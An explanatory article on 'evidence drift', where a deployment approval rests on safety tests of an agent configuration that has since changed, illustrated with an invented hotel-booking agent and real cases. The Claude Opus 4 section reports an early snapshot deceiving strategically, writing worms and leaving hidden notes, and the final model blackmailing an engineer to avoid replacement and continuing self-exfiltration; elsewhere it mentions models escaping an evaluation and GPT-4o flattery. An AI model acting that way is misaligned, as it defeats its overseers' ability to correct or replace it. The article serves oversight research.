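# Evidence drift in AI deployment gates: does the safety scorecard describe the agent that is deployed?

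## Agents, safety scorecards and deployment gates

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or booking a room, and other software carries them out. Organisations usually test agents for safety before using them and record the results in a safety scorecard. An agent is released once it passes a deployment gate, an automatic or human check based on the scorecard. The approval is only as reliable as the match between the scorecard and the agent in use, and a new line in a text file, another model version or an extra tool can change an agent's behaviour within minutes. Evidence drift occurs when the scorecard no longer matches the agent in use but the approval still relies on the old results.

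### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a booking system or remember yesterday's conversation without other software. In the simplest arrangement, that software runs a loop in which it passes a request to the model, carries out the action the model names and feeds the result back. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight components. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they offer the division as a starting point for others to revise.

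The table applies those components to a hotel chain's booking agent, which can find, make and cancel reservations. The hotel chain, the agent and all the figures are invented.

| Component | What it controls | In the invented hotel-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits a task, orders the steps and stops | Find the reservation, read its terms, act, report to the guest |
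| Context and memory | What the model sees, and what carries over between turns | The conversation, the guest's reservations, the cancellation policy |
| Tool and action interfaces | The available actions | Search rooms, make a reservation, cancel a reservation |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions | The prompt, including a line that requires the guest's confirmation before any cancellation |
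| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, networks and processes | Connections to the booking system only |
| Permission model | Which actions run automatically, wait for approval or stay off limits | All three tools run without staff approval |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and logs | A log of every tool call |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries, timeouts, saved progress | Two retries, then a handover to staff |

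The confirmation line is weak because it belongs to operational knowledge. Gertler and colleagues point out that written instructions guide a model without binding it, and that a mandatory check needs a control that the model can't choose to skip. The hotel has no such control, and its cancellation tool runs whenever the model calls it. If a guest only wonders aloud about changing plans, one sentence in the prompt is the only safeguard against the model cancelling the booking.

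The agent definition is everything the deployer specifies that shapes the agent's behaviour: model version, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources (the documents and databases from which the agent fetches information), settings and surrounding code. Commercial platforms already treat much of this as a single versioned object. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent as a "reusable, versioned configuration" that bundles the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, connections to outside services and packaged know-how for particular fields. Any update that changes the configuration raises the version number. However, a developer can override the model, prompt or tools for a single session without changing the version number, and the number does not cover code the deployer has written around the platform.

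### Why the approval concerns the configured system

A model that scores well on a safety benchmark can still be deployed with a tool that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions, therefore treats the decision to deploy as one about a configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and operating context. Nobody has yet validated the method in practice.

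A model that refuses harmful requests on its own can answer them when it runs inside an agent. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five scientific agent harnesses. A request counted as a failure if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer. On plainly worded requests, GPT-5.2 failed 2% of the time on its own, 20% inside one harness, 24% inside another and 72% inside a third. A fourth harness made no difference, and none of the five raised the failure rate of the newer GPT-6-Luna on these requests. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. The study covers only 50 requests from one field, so it does not show how often safe behaviour fails to carry over elsewhere.

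*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a much larger study, found smaller effects on average. It scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct prompting and with three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds left the pooled safety score within two percentage points of direct prompting. The third, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points, at least partly because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options from the question. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

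However, the pooled figure is a poor guide to the single combination of model and scaffold that a deployer runs. On one set of questions, which tested whether models tell users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The deployed agent can also behave more safely than the tested one. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after its models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI measured how often a model would attack systems outside its assigned scope, and found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower with the production harness and prompt than with the research set-up. This figure comes from OpenAI itself and applies only to that evaluation.

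Settings also affect what agents can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. It scored 98.6% at maximum effort in a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the same two features with tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. None of these figures measures safety, but if a change of settings makes an agent far more capable, it is hard to regard it as the same agent that was tested.

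### What a safety scorecard records

A usable scorecard identifies the agent, the tests, the results and the thresholds that the results had to meet. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a scorecard that grew out of work with a large bank. The account comes from Langfuse, whose software stores the records, and many of the scorecard's measures concern quality more than safety. In one run, the model Claude Sonnet answered 150 questions about company filings and failed, with numerical accuracy of 81.3% against a threshold of 85%.

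A complete agent must meet several thresholds at once. For example, an assistant that analyses annual reports must reach 85% on accuracy, 80% on whether the source documents support its answers, 90% on correct tool use and 100% on avoiding prohibited phrases such as "guaranteed returns". An agent that guesses the right ratio without using the calculator loses points on tool use.

The people who approve a deployment do not read logs. According to De Jesus, risk officers and business owners want a single screen that shows what passed, on which dataset, and when it was last checked. The underlying record also holds the prompt version of each run. The screen can still show a pass for an earlier version of the agent, because the date of the last check does not show whether anyone has changed the agent since.

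Srivastava would keep separate records of the test result (with its counts and intervals), the assessment of whether that result supports a particular claim, and the decision to deploy. A passed test then does not authorise deployment by default. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) focuses on whether the record is complete and proposes a card with twelve fields. A card that does not fully identify the scorer, the model or the scope of the test can receive at best a "conditional" verdict.

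The hotel's scorecard has one line that matters most. Testers played guests who talked about cancelling but never confirmed it, and in 200 such trials the agent made 0 unconfirmed cancellations. Zero observed failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate were *p*, a clean run of 200 independent trials would occur with probability (1 − *p*)^200. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, and setting the probability equal to 0.025 gives

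*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/200) ≈ 0.018.

The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.8%, or 18 wrongly cancelled reservations in every 1,000 conversations like those tested. The hotel chain had set its limit at 2% before the test, so the agent passes. Srivastava applies the same calculation to a made-up refund agent with a limit of 10%. An upper bound of 13.7% after 25 clean trials doesn't show whether the agent meets the limit, but 60 clean trials lower the bound to 6.0%, which is within the limit. All these bounds assume that the trials resemble real use, and they hold only for the configuration tested.

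### How a gate turns a scorecard into an approval

In many organisations, a person compares the scorecard with the criteria. UiPath, which sells automation software, gives its customers a checklist for this: at least 30 interactive tests, at least 30 curated test cases, a score of 70% or more, and no regressions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that a common mistake is setting up a checkpoint without stating the pass criteria, which leads approvers to make inconsistent decisions. It also warns against requiring human sign-off for every change regardless of risk, because teams are then tempted to bypass the resulting queue.

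Manual gates are also slow. At the bank De Jesus describes, staff needed weeks to assemble the evidence, under a process designed for credit models that changed twice a year. By the time an approval arrived, the team had often replaced the prompt or model it covered.

An automated gate is part of the release pipeline, the series of scripts that runs when a developer submits a change. Microsoft's *AgentOps GenAIOps GitFlow on GitHub Actions* describes a typical sequence. The pipeline creates a candidate version of the agent from the prompt file, then evaluates that version. The evaluation program returns exit code 0 if every threshold passed, 2 if at least one failed, and 1 if the program itself broke down. Any code other than 0 stops the deployment. The pipeline saves the results and a readable report either way, but it records a deployment only after the candidate has passed.

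A person still approves the step into the production branch. That step does not call the agent, so the approver depends on results from earlier stages. This is reasonable if, in Microsoft's words, "the evaluated agent version is the deployed agent version." The pipeline can guarantee this only for changes that pass through it. If someone edits a live prompt in a web console, no evaluation runs unless the organisation has configured such edits to trigger one.

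### Hashes, digests and signatures

A quick way to check whether two agent definitions are the same, without comparing them line by line, is to compare their digests. A digest is a short string of fixed length that a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure, computes from digital content of practically any size. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same content yields the same digest on every computer, but changing even one character yields a completely different digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The amount by which two digests differ therefore doesn't show how large or important the edit was.

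There are more possible contents than digests, so some different contents must share a digest. Nobody is known to have found such a pair for SHA-256, so engineers treat equal SHA-256 digests as proof of equal content. SHA-1, an older function, is no longer fit for this purpose because researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017.

Anyone can compute a digest, so it does not show who ran a test or approved a result. A digital signature shows who vouched for a statement. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software produces the signature from the private key and the document's digest. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A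 signed statement can still be false, and a thief who obtains the private key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

An attestation, which combines the two tools, is a signed statement that a named check gave a stated result for content with a stated digest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a deployment gate that fetches the signed evidence for the software about to ship and blocks the release if the evidence is missing, if the signature fails or if a log that the evidence cites does not match.

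### A shorter prompt

The invented hotel chain has no such gate. A week after the approval, someone shortens the booking agent's prompt to make replies faster and cheaper, and drops the line that requires confirmation before a cancellation. The model, tools and permissions do not change.

On some platforms the new prompt would reach guests automatically. In Microsoft's Foundry service, even a single prompt edit creates a new agent version, which immediately receives all traffic unless the developer has pinned an earlier version. The shortened prompt has a different digest from the tested one, but the hotel's scorecard contains no digest to compare it with. The dashboard still shows a pass, with 0 unconfirmed cancellations in 200 trials.

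## What evidence drift is and what it is not

The hotel's shortened prompt is a case of evidence drift, which occurs when results from agent definition A are used to support the approval of agent definition B, and the two differ in a way that can change those results.

### What the definition requires

Evidence drift requires more than a difference between the two definitions. The approval must still depend on results from the old agent, which it no longer does if the hotel chain repeats the 200 trials with the shorter prompt or suspends the approval until someone repeats them. The difference must also be able to affect a result on which the approval relies. For example, changing how long the agent waits before it retries a failed connection makes a new agent definition. But if the simulated booking system in the trials never fails, the agent never retries, and the waiting time cannot change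 the result.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, study when a team may reuse an old result after changing an AI pipeline, and their work offers a way to state this condition exactly. For each test *k*, let *D*(*k*) be the smallest set of inputs whose values can change the outcome. These inputs can include data, settings, code and the computing environment. Evidence drift affects test *k* if the approval relies on its old result and some part *d* of the agent definition satisfies

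*d* ∈ *D*(*k*) and *A*(*d*) ≠ *B*(*d*),

where *A*(*d*) and *B*(*d*) are the contents of that part in the two definitions. For the hotel's cancellation test, *D*(*k*) contains at least the model version, the prompt and the cancellation tool.

Nobody can be sure of listing *D*(*k*) completely. A test's record lists declared dependencies, which are the inputs that its developers believe can change the result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call this list sound only if it covers everything in *D*(*k*). If the list has a gap, every declared dependency can match the deployed agent while an unlisted input has changed. That is still evidence drift, but comparing the listed items cannot reveal it.

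To count as evidence drift, the difference only has to be capable of changing a result. The shorter prompt might also lead to 0 unconfirmed cancellations in 200 trials, but the hotel chain won't know until someone runs them. The chain also can't detect evidence drift reliably by comparing scores, because an unchanged agent can score lower on a second run and a changed agent can score the same as before. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) ran one unchanged financial research agent seven times against 149 criteria, and the agent passed between 105 and 123 of them.

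### Other names for the problem

Evidence drift does not have a settled name. The closest match is "eval-prod drift", from an article of that title on the engineering blog tianpan.co. The term refers to the gap between the agent that the testing software loads and the agent that the live system assembles for each request. Unlike evidence drift, it does not depend on anyone having approved the agent.

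"Version drift" has at least two meanings. TAIRC's *Version Drift*, an essay on how institutions should use model evaluations, uses the term for changes in the model, the configuration, the surrounding pipeline or the evaluation. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) uses it only for a suspected silent update of a hosted model.

Other terms describe particular changes. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), which concerns coding agents, "head drift" means that a new version of the code appears after tests have run on an earlier one. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) uses "capability drift" for a changed tool or adapter version and "reference drift" for a change in the official baseline. "Eval drift" sounds similar to "evidence drift", but FutureAGI's *What Is Eval Drift?* uses it for a measurement system that needs maintenance.

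### Similar problems with different causes

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. As TAIRC points out, a corrected scoring error may only require recalculating old results, whereas a new group of users may require new test cases. Evidence drift calls for new tests of the deployed agent or a return to the tested one.

Model drift is a change in the model itself. It causes evidence drift if the deployer moves to another model version and keeps the old approval. If a provider silently alters the model behind a fixed version name, this is model drift without evidence drift. The agent definition has not changed, so a definition hash cannot reveal the change. Evidence drift can also occur when nobody at the deploying organisation edits anything. According to TAIRC, Google points its "latest" Gemini aliases at a new release when one becomes available. The deployer's configuration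 file stays the same, but the agent definition changes because it includes the model version that the alias selects. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed control framework, would suspend an agent in such a case until it passed a new validation.

User inputs can change while the agent stays the same. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* lists shifting user patterns as one cause of gradual decline in performance after deployment. For example, a cancelled festival might lead hundreds of the hotel's guests to ask about group bookings, a topic the testers never tried. The old results would still describe the deployed agent, but on a different mix of conversations from the one it now handles.

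An agent's behaviour can also shift within one long session. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures this in coding sessions, partly by checking whether the agent starts to break a simple rule about its output. The growing conversation influences the model, but the deployer did not specify that conversation, so the agent definition does not change during the session. If the safety tests covered only short sessions, the evidence was incomplete from the start.

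A benchmark may become outdated because users face new risks or because models have learned its questions. Some organisations set a time limit on evaluation results. The registry in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) marks an agent as stale when too many days have passed since its last evaluation, even if nothing has changed. TAIRC argues that age alone does not invalidate a result. A time limit still helps guard against unnoticed changes, but an expired result for an unchanged agent is not evidence drift.

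Finally, a test may have been poor from the start. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) traced one weakness in a set of automatic gates to how a verifier assembled its evidence, and concluded that gates and evaluators themselves need validation. If the hotel's testers had never played a guest who only wondered aloud about cancelling, the scorecard would have missed the main risk on the day of approval, and keeping the prompt fixed would not have helped.

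### How the tested and deployed agents come apart

An agent usually has several parts that different teams release separately. tianpan.co lists roughly seven, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the safety filters. The live system may use a different combination of these parts from the one loaded in the test harness, even if no one has been careless.

An urgent prompt edit is a common cause of evidence drift. In an example from tianpan.co, an agent starts producing a banned phrase at 2 a.m., and someone fixes the prompt in a web-based prompt-management tool. The live agent recovers, but the test harness keeps testing the old prompt, which it reads from a file in the code repository. Such edits take effect quickly. Langfuse's *Prompt management at scale* gives a default delay of up to 60 seconds before running applications use the new version, and PostHog's *Prompt management*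 gives five minutes. Firebase's *Version templates using Remote Config* warns developers that live requests use an edited template almost immediately.

The same split can happen in reverse. An engineer adds test cases and adjusts the prompt in the repository until they pass. The scores improve, but the live agent fetches its prompt from a separate registry, so users never receive the adjusted prompt.

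A feature flag is a switch that changes software for some or all users without a new release. LaunchDarkly's *AI Configs* describes rules that give particular users a different prompt or model. If a flag gives free users a more concise agent and the harness runs with that flag off, the tests cover only the paying users' version.

A test harness can also keep an old prompt in memory. tianpan.co's *The Eval Harness That Ran on Yesterday's Prompt Template* illustrates this with a timeline that names no organisation. At 9:02 a team releases version 38 of a prompt. The harness still has version 37 in memory from startup and reports the same good scores until someone restarts it at 17:03, so users spend eight hours talking to an untested agent. Caching can also cause the opposite mismatch. Langfuse's *Core Concepts* notes that the first requests after an update may still use the old prompt, so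 a test of the new version can finish before any user receives it.

Registry labels separate the two definitions less visibly. Langfuse stores every saved prompt as a numbered version that nobody can alter, and a label such as "production" points to one of those versions. Applications normally request a prompt by its label. According to Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control*, they receive the production version by default if they specify neither a label nor a number. Moving the label from version 12 to version 9 therefore changes the live agent without changing its code. A reader can spot the mismatch if the scorecard gives the version number of the tested prompt, but not if it identifies the prompt only as "production". Some Langfuse plans let administrators restrict who can move a label, which reduces accidental changes but does not link the label to a test result.

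Someone can also change the agent between the check and the release. Security engineers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that checks a file by name and then opens it by name. If an attacker swaps the file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. A deployment pipeline has the same weakness if it tests the prompt a label points to and then looks up the label again at release. *Loop Engineering* records a case in which a code review produced a new version after the tests had finished. The system discarded the old approval and test evidence, which prevented evidence drift.

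Tools can change without anyone touching the agent's files. In another example from tianpan.co, a calendar team renames a field from "attendee_emails" to "invitees". The live agent now uses the changed tool, while the harness still tests against a saved copy of the old one.

### Hard cases

A whitespace edit counts as evidence drift only if the whitespace reaches the model. If someone adds a blank line to a configuration file and the program discards it when reading the file, the model receives the same input and there is no evidence drift, even though the file's digest has changed. An extra line break inside the prompt does reach the model and can change its output, so it counts as evidence drift even if a harmful effect is unlikely.

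Small prompt edits, which developers often treat as harmless, can break the structure of a model's answers. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the share of answers with a broken structure rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied the required output format instead of stating it. Because that edit changed the wording, the result is weak evidence about formatting changes such as a stray line break. An organisation may decide to ignore some formatting changes, but Mukhopadhyay and Nalla would require it to write the exemption into its release policy, where reviewers can examine it. Without a written exemption, any difference in digest counts as a change.

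**An unchanged prompt with a new document index.** Changing the index is evidence drift for every test whose result can depend on the documents the agent retrieves, because the index is a retrieval source and therefore part of the agent definition. For example, if the hotel's agent looks up its cancellation policy in an index, a rebuilt index might return an old policy that allows immediate cancellation. The agent might then cancel bookings that it previously left alone, even though the prompt's digest still matches. Tests in which the agent retrieves nothing are unaffected.

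Live data needs different treatment, because room availability changes every minute and no scorecard could be updated that often. It makes sense to count the connection to the booking system as part of the agent definition and the available rooms as an input. The tests should then cover a realistic range of availability.

**A return to an earlier approved version.** If the hotel chain restores the complete definition that passed the 200 trials, the tested and deployed agents are the same again, so the evidence drift ends and the old record can be useful again. *AgentEval*, a system for assessing agents, keeps a past judgment on file unchanged and separately checks whether it still supports a current report (Gao, 2026).

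However, a rollback often restores only one part. Moving the "production" label back restores the old prompt but leaves the model and tools as they are. If the hotel chain has changed its model version since the trials, the old prompt and the new model are an untested combination, which is evidence drift. Even a complete rollback may not restore the approval, because the gate that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla propose also rejects results that have passed their maximum age, come from a different deployment setting or follow superseded rules. Those are valid reasons to retest, but they are not evidence drift.

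**An A/B variant served to 5% of users.** An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions and compares the outcomes. If only the main version has safety results, there is evidence drift only for the 5% of users who get the variant. The small share limits how many people are affected, but the main version's results still don't apply to the variant. If the hotel's agent handled 2,000 conversations a day, 100 would be with the untested variant.

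The experiment may not reveal the problem either. According to tianpan.co, teams often judge such variants by a single measure, such as the share of users who click thumbs-up, and can miss a decline in tool-call accuracy. There is no evidence drift if the variant has passed its own safety tests, or if the approvers have allowed the experiment on other grounds, for example because staff confirm every cancellation.

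**Replacing the grading model without changing the agent** is not evidence drift, because the tested and deployed agents are identical. It can still have a large effect on the scores. In one comparison from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, three versions of a grader gave the same eight saved answers average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10.

Relying on the old score after such a change is still stale reuse, which means using a stored result after something that can affect it has changed. Evidence drift is the kind of stale reuse where the change is in the agent definition.

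A team that sees only a falling score cannot tell whether the agent or the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and regularly asking the current grader to score them again. The answers and the human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores suggests that the grader has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. If the hotel chain has kept its 200 test conversations, a new grader can score them without new trials of the agent.

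## Cases in which the tested version was not the released one

Most of the documented cases come from AI laboratories and public leaderboards, since a hotel chain has little reason to publish its scorecard. They concern models and chatbots more often than complete agents, and some of the tests measured popularity or puzzle-solving instead of safety. But as with the hotel's shortened prompt, people could read a result under a product's name while using a different version of it.

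### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's place on a public leaderboard. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". In the same list of highlights, it invited readers to download Maverick.

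The experimental version took second place. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), testers then reported that Maverick performed very differently on other platforms, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The published answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With LMArena's style correction switched on, the experimental version ranked fifth.

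LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. The 30-place drop probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models have similar scores. The Decoder notes that even older systems such as Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. Still, a developer who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one that had earned that rank.

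Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven performance on services that had not yet set up the model properly, and denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. His explanation is plausible for some of the complaints. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested several open models through different hosting companies and found that every model's scores varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and these problems were worse for newer models than for established ones. But hosting problems cannot explain the leaderboard entry, because Meta had submitted a customised model.

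Meta had partly disclosed the difference by accurately naming the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, readers were not told that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. They also found no guarantee that a ranked version matched the one available to the public. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. LMArena's organisers disputed the account, saying that they publish a score only for the model a provider releases, but this is hard to reconcile with Maverick's first ranking.

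Choosing the best of many variants inflates its score even if the provider releases the winner unchanged. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating would, on average, be about 20 points (2 standard deviations) above the true value. New votes on the released model would remove this bias.

Arena now addresses both problems. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a provider that wants a leaderboard score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena finds that the two differ, it removes the entry until it can test again. A score based on pre-release votes is only preliminary until enough new votes arrive. An undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model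 Evaluation*, contains the same requirements.

The written confirmation still depends on the provider's word. It also covers only the model, not the system prompt that the April 2026 policy lets the provider choose for the test.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is an older ARC Prize benchmark of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new o3 model on 100 unpublished puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation.

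When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize added a notice to its December article the same day and began calling the earlier version "o3-preview". Six days later it published a retest, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), in which the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort.

At medium effort, the model returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been correct, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's lower result. At high effort, the model returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be the easier ones. If the model had answered all 100 tasks, its score could have been between about 30% and 93%.

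OpenAI and ARC Prize described several differences between the two versions:

- The released o3 was a different model, and it could process images as well as text.
- It did not have access to as much computation as the preview.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI tasks.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other product uses.

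These changes occurred together, so the retest cannot show how much of the drop each one caused. The "low" reasoning effort setting on the released model is also not equivalent to six samples on the preview.

The December scores remain valid for the preview. Citing them to approve the released o3 would have been a case of evidence drift, and the notice of 16 April was enough to reveal it. For four months before that notice, readers had a score under the name o3 but no released model to compare it with.

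### Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4

During training, a laboratory saves copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo judged that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but advised against deploying the snapshot internally or publicly.

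Anthropic published this advice in the model's *System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests released with the model that May. Anthropic attributed most, but not all, of the behaviour to the early snapshot's strong tendency to obey harmful system prompts, a fault it had not yet corrected. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt for a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic nevertheless called the increase in this behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

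Anthropic then trained the model further and released it. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version and relied mainly on similar scenarios in its own automated audits. It concluded that the final model behaved in these scenarios roughly as other deployed models did. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic describes the problems of early versions, such as occasionally agreeing to help plan terrorist attacks, as "largely resolved".

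The company also reported unfavourable findings about the final model. In one fictional scenario, the model read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave no other way of avoiding replacement. Anthropic also found that if the model believed it had already begun copying itself off the company's servers, it usually continued. The company added a remedy for this very late in training, and wrote that the behaviour was still largely present at release.

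These findings make it less likely that Anthropic reported only reassuring results, but they do not replace a repeat of Apollo's tests. The tester, the scenarios and the snapshot all changed between Apollo's advice and the release, so no single comparison isolates the effect of the later training. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a commenter praised the system card overall but said it was strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final model.

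Anthropic set aside an unfavourable result from the snapshot on the grounds that the model had changed. This is not evidence drift, because Anthropic did not use the snapshot's results to support the approval. Neither the old result nor the change to the model shows whether the new version has the same fault.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A difference between two scores may also be due to chance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. In results from April and May 2026, one checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10.

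The later checkpoint succeeded six times and the first three times, but these results don't establish that the later one was twice as capable. If both checkpoints were equally likely to succeed, and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The 95% intervals for their success rates also overlap widely, from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the second.

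Ten runs of each checkpoint are also too few to show that the two are equivalent. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would have needed about 42 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With so few runs, the only safe course is to report each result under its own checkpoint.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the new instruction directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The chatbot began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan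 (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recount.

xAI already required a code review for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. The company promised additional checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for incidents around the clock, IT-Online reports. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another controversy in February.

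Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice an edit, provided that the published file matches the prompt in use. Someone who can bypass the review, as happened in May, may also leave the public file unchanged. It can be hard to tell which behaviour a prompt change caused. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was responsible.

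In July 2025, xAI changed Grok 4's prompt to address two problems it had found after the model's release, and it published the new text. When a user asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought, it looked for what xAI or its founder, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. Willison (2025) identified the most relevant addition as a line that told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of others such as past versions of Grok.

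Although xAI authorised and published this edit, any earlier test results came from Grok 4 with the old instructions. The surname problem also shows that the same prompt and model can give different answers as the web changes, so a test from before the meme spread could have missed the fault.

Ezell and colleagues point out that a developer's system prompt applies by default in the developer's own interface, but companies that call the model directly may receive no such prompt. The edits to Grok's prompt on X therefore did not necessarily affect other companies' agents that used the same model.

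A model can also change after its product is released. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI later wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. Good results for each change on its own therefore did not show that the combined version would behave well.

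### What readers could know, and when

The table shows which part differed between the tested and released versions and, separately, what information was available to the public. It leaves out Mythos Preview because the institute's two results are already for separate checkpoints.

| Case | What differed | Public information about the difference | Same test on the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
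| Llama 4 Maverick | The model | The word "experimental" at release; a clear explanation only after testers complained | Yes, within a week |
| o3 | The model, its training data and the available computation | OpenAI's confirmation on the day of release | Yes, six days after release |
| Claude Opus 4 | The model snapshot | Apollo's advice and Anthropic's explanation in the system card | No; Anthropic ran similar tests of its own |
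| Grok, May 2025 | The prompt | xAI's statement after users had seen the effects | The incident did not involve a published test score |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | The prompt | xAI's announcement and the new text | The incident did not involve a published test score |

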